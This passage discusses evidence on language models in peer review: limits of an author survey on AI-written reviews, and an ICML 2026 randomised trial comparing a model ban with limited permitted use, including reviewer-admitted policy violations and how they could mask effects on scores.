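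The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The AI reviews also gave no scores or recommendations. Authors may have been kinder to reviews that couldn't formally count against them, and they did prefer the AI reviews more strongly than the committee did. The missing scores matter more for evaluating AI as a judge of research, because without them there is nothing to compare with citations or replications.

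In a randomised experiment described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), ICML 2026 assigned some of its papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One policy banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) or average scores (3.31 and 3.32).

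This is good evidence that permission to use a model for limited help doesn't shift scores or decisions on average. It is much weaker evidence about letting a model judge, because neither policy allowed that. In a later anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. If some reviewers in both groups let a model judge the paper, comparing the groups would partly obscure the effect. For example, if a model chose the score for 15% of reviewers under one policy and 5% under the other, and each of those scores was 0.3 points too high, the two averages would differ by only 0.03 points.

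A model's help could also make reviewers' scores less accurate without changing the average score or the acceptance rate, if it led them to overrate some papers and underrate as many others. ICML could test this in a few years by checking whether scores from the two groups predict citations equally well. That test would measure how well people predict impact with a model's help. A developer who wants to reward AI-written papers would still need to track what happens to papers that a model scored by itself.
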